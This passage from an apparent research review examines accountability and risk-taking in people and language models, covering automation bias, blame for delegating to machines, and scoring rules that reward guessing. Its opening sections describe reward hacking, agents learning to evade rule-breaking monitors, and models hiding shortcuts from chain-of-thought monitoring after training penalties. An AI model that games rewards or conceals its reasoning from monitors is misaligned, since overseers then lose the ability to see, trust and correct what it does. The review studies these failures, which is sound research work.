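Many developers keep rewarding results and add a monitor, usually another AI system, that penalises violations of the rules. Baum's analysis shows when this fails. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and succeeds half the time if it obeys the rules. Breaking them raises its chance of success to 90%. The monitor catches 20% of violations, and each one it catches costs the agent 1. On average, the agent earns 0.5 by obeying and

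0.9 − (0.2 × 1) = 0.7

by breaking the rules, so training favours breaking them. A penalty of 3 would reverse this, because breaking the rules would earn only 0.9 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.3. But if further training made the agent better at avoiding detection, and the monitor caught only 5% of violations, the average would rise to 0.9 − (0.05 × 3) = 0.75. More training would then make the agent less safe.

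Baum also doubts that separate training in good behaviour is enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but starts a contest that developers might have to win every time. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

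A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces while it works on a problem. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this could detect reward hacking far better than looking only at a model's actions and answers. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it was watching. They also warned that making the monitor's verdict part of the reward could teach models to hide what they were doing.

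Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

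The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to words associated with hacking, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same percentage, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

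In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. Training had penalised certain words, and leaving them out was easier than giving up the shortcuts. This explanation does not require the model to have wanted to defend itself, as accountable people do when they rationalise a position they have already taken.

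The AI company Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT) to the training signal at least twice, according to the safety research group Redwood Research. The group's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research considers this an organisational failure that would be much more dangerous with more powerful systems.

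Training a model without penalising its reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning is honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models consistently learned to hack their rewards. When the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour, the model still hacked, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Some tests also showed wider misbehaviour as a result of the hacking, but others did not.

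Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. To confirm such progress, developers have to check what a model does as well as what it writes. Anyone who had read only the reasoning in Google's training run would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

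## How language models take risks under different scoring and feedback

After training, a language model no longer learns from each reward, but it may still respond to being told how it will be scored. Researchers can measure this by asking it hard factual questions. When the model is unsure, it can say "I don't know" or risk a guess, and its willingness to guess may depend on the penalty for a wrong answer.

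Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, partly because most tests reward guessing. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than 0 however small p is. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

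Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that answer might earn 3 or 4 points out of ten, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

### When a guess is worth the risk

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L

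Suppose the evaluator wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. The penalty that achieves this is L = t/(1 − t). Answering then beats "I don't know" when

p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p − pt > t − pt, which leaves p > t.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The table shows the average score from answering under this penalty and two smaller ones.

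| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The version *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), has the correct figure.

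This rule rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, but luck averages out over many questions. The penalty is harder to choose because no single threshold suits every question. An invented weight limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring in each question. The evaluator can describe it as a penalty of 3 for errors or as 75% credit for "I don't know", since both make answering worthwhile at the same level of confidence. A person who hates losses might react differently to the two descriptions, but in a small check, the models performed similarly under both.

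### What models do when they know the scoring

The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Two OpenAI models answered them first with no mention of scoring, then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Scoring stated? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
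| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no scoring stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56, so only about 9% of its extra answers were right. Declining those questions had been sensible unless the penalty for an error was less than about a tenth of a point.

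This is a large response to a short note, but the note also included an instruction to make a best guess, and GPT-5-mini may have followed it without working out what the scoring implied.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question when it was told the penalty. The answers it gave without being told would have averaged 0.05 under the same scoring. For Grok 4, the figures were 0.22 and 0.02.

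At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, either because they overestimated what they knew or because they didn't apply the threshold.

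Some earlier models often answered even when refusing was always the best choice. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), one scoring rule gave nothing for a right answer and took away a point for a wrong one, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. Telling models about the risk improved their scores when the penalty for errors was high, but not when it was low.

Models can also have a default attitude to this risk when nobody states a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o became more likely to decline a question as its confidence fell, and was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. That would be the right threshold if an error lost the model about 3.3 points. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave its possible answers, adjusted to match how often it was right.

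### Why developers might accept more errors

A model that makes fewer errors can look worse if it is judged only on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four larger models respond to every question twice and give an answer only if the two responses agreed. This cut errors, but it also lowered each model's share of correct answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated the scoring, the method raised the average score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. With no penalty, the model used the second response to choose its better answer instead of declining.

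Training can create a similar problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its stated confidence less reliable. The paper proposes adding a Brier score to the reward, so that a confident mistake is penalized more than a hesitant one. Forecasters in the ten-month tournament also received Brier scores.

Developers have also tried to train one model to follow whatever confidence target a user sets. Earlier attempts failed to make a model distinguish between targets, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which presents the first method to succeed. The method aims for the model to be right on at least the target share of the questions it answers.

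A target for average accuracy is a looser standard than the threshold rule. A model with a target of 75% could be 95% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the other half, and still meet the target by being right 77.5% of the time. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the less certain answers would lose an average of 0.6 points each.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis compares how often current models give wrong answers when they don't know something. At launch, the main score on its AA-Omniscience test added a point for each right answer, subtracted a point for each wrong answer and gave zero for declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

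Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
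| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the others come from its October post "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

The effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, can affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The gap between the OpenAI and Google models may therefore be partly due to their settings. Comparisons over time also need care, because the firm updated the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

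The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The newer model's accuracy had not fallen, so it had not simply become reluctant to answer.

In these rates, a wrong answer counts the same whether the model was knowingly guessing or was confidently mistaken, and a lucky guess counts as a right answer. The rates alone therefore can't distinguish a model whose developer rewarded guessing in training from a model that cannot tell what it knows.

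A model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers overall. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions. Those errors were about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, a rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

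### Gambles with known odds

When a model answers a question, its choice depends on both its estimate of how likely it is to be right and its tolerance for risk. Gambles with known odds help separate the two. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also separates them, by studying how models' beliefs about a risk relate to their decisions. Most of the models tested had a consistent attitude to risk within each domain, and these attitudes differed between models. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models also differ in which signs of risk they respond to and how flexibly they adjust.

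Cautious choices can be misleading, however. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payout is

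(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. A player who cared only about the average would pay any price, but people usually offer only a small amount. Most of the models did too. With a setting that allowed some randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 named a finite price, and the median was $10.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game, in one version stopping it after 20 tosses. That leaves 21 possible endings, including 20 tails in a row, and each adds $1 to the average payout, for a total of $21. This version is worth less than the original because it lacks the largest prizes, so someone who would pay $10 for the original should not pay more than that for the shorter game. Yet 26 of the 28 models now offered $21 or close to it.

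In another version, the player had $10,000 and would play 100 games at the same price, so they could pay at most $100 per game. Thirteen models offered the full $100. The models also responded weakly or inconsistently when Huang and colleagues changed the player's job. Only six raised their offers steadily as the player went from a sorter of farm produce to a nurse to a computer systems manager.

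The low prices in the original game therefore did not come from a general dislike of risk. The models may have learned that people name small numbers when discussing this famous puzzle, and switched to calculating when the game had an exact answer. Asking them to imagine being human made some responses more human-like, but about two thirds of the patterns stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues based their idea of a human response on earlier research rather than testing people on the same questions. They also turned off most models' extended reasoning and asked for only a number. Their results still matter for experiments on accountability because a model might look cautious in one investment task and maximise the average payoff in another.

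### Responsibility and personas

Accountability also involves responsibility for a result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how agents share that responsibility, using many copies of one language model, Llama-3.3-70B. In a game, each agent searched for food at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but a greater chance of being caught by a predator, and the agents had to learn this from experience.

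After 120 rounds alone, the agents played 60 rounds in pairs. Each chose a location, the pair went to the midpoint, and they split the reward or loss equally. Each agent then said how much of the credit or blame was its own. The researchers compared the results with those of 764 people who had played the same game.

Okada and colleagues gave agents different personas in their instructions, each stating the agent's attitude to risk and its intention to seek or avoid risk. The personas substantially changed the agents' choices when they played alone.

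| Persona | Average location (1–9) | Average reward per round | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 3.11 | 7.70 | 15% |
| Neutral | 4.45 | 12.09 | 27% |
| Risk-seeking | 7.18 | 14.68 | 58% |

Agents without a persona chose an average location of 4.26, compared with 4.94 for people. Risk-taking earned more on average in this game, as it did in Tilburg, so the risk-averse persona reduced earnings. Okada and colleagues warn that small changes to a persona could unintentionally make an agent take excessive risks.

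In pairs, agents moved toward their partners' choices, as people did. People also reacted to each other's latest moves, but agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. Agents gave less weight to their partners' results, too. In the model fitted to the choices, this weight averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

People and agents both took more credit for successes than blame for failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.08 for people and 0.03 for agents. In both groups, those who had made the riskier choice took more responsibility. This effect was stronger after a failure for people and after a success for agents.

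The agents' statements about responsibility were largely unconnected to their behavior. People who cared more about their partners' results also divided credit and blame more evenly. This link was weaker for the agents, and it disappeared after the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. An overseer who asked these agents who was to blame would therefore have learned little about how they would act next. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, which was already old by late 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

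### Do the human explanations apply to models?

Accountable people may change how much risk they take because they expect a reward. Models behave in a partly similar way, guessing more or less often when told how their answers will be scored. But a trained model does not gain from a high score as a student gains from earning money. It may be repeating behaviour that training rewarded, or following an instruction. The DeepSeek model whose behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader is somewhat stronger evidence that a model can take its evaluator into account.

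Other evidence suggests that promising rewards does little to help models succeed at tasks. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on 60 tasks, with 240 runs in total. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su measured success rather than risk-taking, so the experiment does not show whether mentioning incentives would change how much risk agents take.

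Su's review also lists principal-agent games that Phelps and Ranson ran with language models. Such games are a natural starting point for research on accountability because the agent's instructions or interests can conflict with what the principal wants.

The empathy gap is harder to apply to language models, because they may not feel anything. But a model could still misjudge how much risk others want, which is what Pollmann and colleagues mean by the term. Researchers could test for this by asking a model to predict a user's choice and comparing the prediction with the actual choice. This method is practical, since the agents in the food-gathering game made predictions about their partners before every joint choice. Those agents gave little weight to their partners' results, but that isn't evidence of an empathy gap, because an agent can predict someone's wishes accurately and still ignore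 them.

Comparing a model's choices for others with its choices for itself would also be difficult, because a model has no money of its own. A researcher who tells it to invest for itself is asking it to play a role, and its answer may reflect that role more than its attitude to risk.

People may also choose an option because they can defend it. The closest evidence for models is that they tended to claim more credit than blame, but they did so after choosing, and it had little connection to what they chose. Google's accidental training run shows that a penalty can change what a model writes about its shortcuts without making it take fewer. Neither result shows that a model chooses differently because it expects to be questioned.

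### An experiment on early and late judgement

A brief search found no study that gave language models the before-and-after reward design from Tilburg, or told them that they would have to justify a risky choice. Researchers could adapt the design by asking a model to invest for a user and changing one sentence of the instructions. That sentence would say that nobody will rate the choice, that the user will rate it before the draw or after it, or that the user will ask for reasons. Every run would start a new conversation, so earlier luck could not affect the choice. The risky and safe options should have equal average payoffs, because a model that calculates averages might otherwise invest everything in every condition. Some runs would state how much risk the user wants, so that researchers could count how often the model follows that preference. The main test would compare the choices models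 make when the rating comes before the draw with those they make when it comes after, using several models and several wordings of each sentence.

Such an experiment could be much larger than the original Tilburg experiment, which could reliably detect a difference between early and late rewards only if it was around 20 points or more. If a model's choices varied as much as the students' did, detecting a difference of 5 points would take 16 times as many runs as the Tilburg experiment had agents, or about 530 per condition. These runs would give a precise result for one model, but other models would still need to be tested.

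To help explain any effect, researchers could also tell some models that the user rewards good luck and others that the user ignores it. If ratings given after the outcome changed choices only when the user rewarded luck, the models would be responding to the rating they expected. If being asked for reasons changed their choices even when no rating would follow, that would be better evidence that models have something like the human wish to defend oneself.

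These conditions would test how a model responds to a description of accountability, since the ratings would have no real consequences for it. To test the effect of actual rewards, researchers could train separate copies of a small model on ratings people gave either before or after the draw. They could then give every copy the same investments, without mentioning ratings, and compare how much risk each took.

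## People who answer for automated decisions

Most automated decisions involve a person who approves the system's output, can override it, or chose to use the system. That person may have to answer for a bad result even if the system caused it. Accountability could make people check the system more carefully, but it could also make them defer to the system if they expect less blame for mistakes made by following it.

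Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive deference to automated systems. People with this bias use a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. The bias leads to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, where someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

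### Accountability in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how often people make these errors. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

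Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain what they did. The aid was also useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

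Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of task in *Accountability and automation bias*. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both goals give people a reason to check the gauges. Someone who had to answer only for responding quickly would have less reason to check them, because checking takes time.

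*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found less encouraging results for professional pilots, whose performance in a simulator did not change significantly when experimenters imposed accountability on them. Pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors.

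Accountability may matter most when a system is often wrong. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports an experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were held accountable.

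Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts, which changed the players' scores and the computer's scores, but the combined score did not differ significantly between groups. Accountability may explain the difference in sharing, but so could simply expecting to be observed.

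### Checking what an AI system has written

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested accountability for checking AI-generated text in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played marketing employees who had to accept or reject four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained errors. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order instead of only those above $50.

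Le and Kunz told one group to check everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency about checking. Each extra point on that measure raised the odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours by about 75%. An experiment in which 160 retail workers reviewed an AI-written summary of customer feedback found a similar pattern.

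This evidence for accountability is weaker than it first appears. Le and Kunz's regressions are based on how accountable participants felt rather than which instructions they received, so they have the same problem as the comparison between pilots. Apart from its link with complacency, felt accountability had no significant association with accepting the errors. For the post about shipping, the estimates imply that people who felt less accountable were slightly less likely to accept the error overall, though this could easily be chance. The instructions also asked the two groups for different amounts of checking, which could affect the results even if nobody expected to justify anything.

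Another of the experiments compared process and outcome accountability. An AI-written letter blamed a customer's power supply for a faulty television, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. Some participants expected to be evaluated on how well they followed the company's procedures, and others on results such as customer satisfaction. Among participants accountable for following procedures, the more complacent were more inclined to trust the letter. This was not the case among those accountable for results. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake following procedures for checking whether an answer is right. On average, however, participants accountable for results were no less inclined to trust the letter than those accountable for following procedures.

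Accountability might also make people reject useful advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, propose that people who face more accountability pay more attention to an adviser's flaws and hold those flaws against algorithms more than against people. An accountable manager could then reject an algorithm because it is wrong 10% of the time, even if the alternative is wrong more often.

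People may also follow an algorithm selectively, accepting its advice when it matches their stereotypes. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found this in a survey experiment in the Netherlands and designed a second experiment to test whether accountability reduces it (*Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*). In a trial in India, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, participants forecast demand for a product. The trial varies accountability for AI errors separately from trust in the AI tool and is due to run until December 2027.

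### Blame for delegating to a machine

Some people hand a decision over to a machine entirely. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its competitor Lufthansa blamed its own automated booking system for a jump in ticket prices. The president of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can escape blame by delegating decisions to machines.

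Feier and colleagues had 149 participants each solve ten logic puzzles and then choose whose answers would count for another participant. They could use their own answers or delegate, either to another person or to a machine, depending on their group. A computer picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and the other participant earned money if the chosen answer to it was right. The researchers programmed the machine to make as many errors as the people in the room, so that neither was the better choice.

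The participants affected by these choices could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, with 10 points worth €1. They stated an amount for each possible case before learning which one applied.

| Decision-maker's choice | Average reward after a right answer | Average reward after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Used own answers (could have delegated to a person) | 20.3 | 7.3 |
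| Delegated to a person | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| Used own answers (could have delegated to a machine) | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| Delegated to a machine | 27.0 | 13.0 |

On average, decision-makers received a reward even after a wrong answer. Those who had delegated to a machine received 4.4 points more than those who had made the error themselves (p = .04). Those who had delegated to a person received only 1.0 point more, which was not a significant difference (p = .56). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

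That conclusion requires a test of whether the machine's advantage was larger than the person's. The two differ by about 3.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about .20. When the answer was right, delegating to a machine also earned 3.2 points more than using one's own answers, although this was not significant either. Evaluators may therefore have slightly favoured using the machine in general, rather than excusing its failures. A right answer made a much larger difference, 13 to 15 points.

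The participants did not seem to delegate to avoid blame. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .28). People who thought they had made many errors delegated more often. However, *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, lists strategic delegation of responsibility among the ways people misuse AI, so the results from this one task may not apply elsewhere.

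Delegation might also make people feel less responsible, whatever others think of them. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that a decision aid can become a "moral buffer" between its user and the consequences of a decision. But in an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), cited by Feier and colleagues, people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as those who shared it with another person.

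### Blame within a team

People may receive more of the blame for a mistake when they work with an AI system than when they work with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. The studies described a loan officer who worked with either a human colleague or an AI system. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the description didn't indicate who had caused it. Participants rated the loan officer's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being the loan officer.

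| Study and situation | Responsibility with a human colleague | Responsibility with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Judging oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2: Judging someone else, serious harm | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2: Judging someone else, minor harm | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3: Judging oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4: Judging someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4: Judging oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People held the loan officer more responsible in the AI team every time, by 7 to 14 points. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually avoid blame. The second study suggests that they did this because they thought the AI system had less freedom to act than a human colleague would have.

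These findings seem to contradict those of Feier and colleagues, but the situations differ. Someone who delegates a whole task no longer takes part in it, whereas a loan officer who works alongside an AI system could have questioned its output. The loan officer's mistake was also a moral wrong, while the mistake in Feier and colleagues' experiment was a wrong answer to a puzzle. The evidence for extra blame is stronger because it comes from more people and several studies, but all of those studies used hypothetical scenarios about bank loans.

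### When following the system is the safer choice

When doctors use AI, outsiders can judge them by comparing what they did with what the system recommended. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. If the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care.

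In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if it had also missed it. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist was not clearly better off than one who had used no AI.

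The jurors had some reason to treat the warning as evidence, since it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often such warnings are false. Suppose a system flags 100 scans and only ten show a real problem. A radiologist who dismisses any one of these warnings has a 90% chance of being right, but a jury will hear only about a case in which the warning was correct. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling jurors the system's error rate could help the radiologist's defence. Without that information, the safest course for the radiologist may be to order further tests for all 100 patients, 90 of whom don't need them.

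A simple calculation shows when fear of blame would lead a professional to follow a system against their own better judgement. Suppose that a doctor and an AI system recommend different treatments, exactly one of which is right, and that the doctor's choice is right with probability q. If the treatment fails, the doctor expects blame F after following the system and blame O after overriding it. Following the system brings less expected blame when

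q × F < (1 − q) × O

which means that q is below O/(O + F). If both kinds of failure bring equal blame, this threshold is 50%, and the doctor who wants to avoid blame will also choose the treatment that is more likely to work. If overriding brings three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 75%. A doctor who is 70% sure can then expect 0.7 units of blame for following the system and 0.9 for overriding it. Following the system is safer for the doctor, but it reduces the patient's chance of getting the right treatment from 70% to 30%.

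It is unclear how often blame is this unequal. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested a similar concern about judges in two preregistered survey experiments and did not find the expected patterns of blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. If people instead blamed a judge more for deferring to an algorithm than for overriding it, the threshold would fall below 50%, and a judge who feared blame would override good advice too often.

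These studies measure what outsiders think but not how doctors or judges respond. The puzzle experiment measured both. Its participants were treated slightly better after a failure if they had delegated to the machine, yet they did not delegate significantly more to it. Professionals who face lawsuits have more to lose and may pay closer attention to how others will judge them, but this needs a direct test.

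### Overseers who cannot intervene

Critics object that naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no real chance to prevent mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", in which someone is responsible on paper but relies on the machine in practice. Feier and colleagues discuss a related idea from Elish (2019), who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for accidents they could not control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

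Suppose an employee has to approve 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. That leaves only 2.4 minutes per decision, so the employee can check 48 properly and has to approve the other 152 more or less on trust. If the system makes ten mistakes a day and the employee picks cases at random, proper checks will cover only two or three of the mistakes. Threatening the employee with blame might improve the choice of cases, but checking all 200 properly would still take about 25 more hours than the employee has.

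The experiments on accountability provide little evidence about people in this position. Le and Kunz told some participants that they had several other urgent tasks. Feeling less accountable was clearly associated with complacency only among those with both this heavy workload and a complicated procedure to follow. That suggests accountability may matter most under pressure, but these participants only had to imagine being busy. They also had all the information they needed to find the error and were free to reject the AI's work.

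The findings on blame strengthen the objection. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study held the person more responsible because they saw the AI system as constrained. But in a real workplace, a quota, a lack of information or a rule against overriding the system may constrain the person just as much. An outsider who doesn't know this will probably overestimate what the person could have done.

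One reply is that accountability should move to whoever set up the system. An employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, what information they see and whether they can stop a decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. Someone who answers for the whole system has a reason to fix problems that a reviewer has no power to fix.

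Moving accountability upward does not guarantee that anyone has control. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists for Credo AI, a company that sells tools for governing AI. They report that regulators want to hold the organisation using an AI agent responsible, but that organisations can struggle to oversee every agent. Some have thousands, many of them created by employees without technical training. An organisation that cannot oversee all its agents may have to use fewer of them or restrict what they can do without permission.

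Reviewers should not necessarily stop being accountable either, since accountability reduced errors among students who had the time and information to check. An employer could find out whether its reviewers have enough of both by adding decisions with known mistakes to their normal workload, much as the experimenters did. It could then judge the reviewers' work before a real mistake harmed anyone. If nearly all of them missed the planted mistakes, the employer would have good reason to look first at the workload or the system. If one reviewer missed far more than colleagues with the same cases and amount of time, it would be fair to ask that reviewer why.

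## Approval before use and liability after harm

Governments face a similar choice about whole organisations. They can check a company's precautions before it uses a risky technology, or let it go ahead and make it pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School argues that the choice should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

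Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they understand their risks better than officials do. Regulation has the advantage when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is hard to trace or affects many people slightly.

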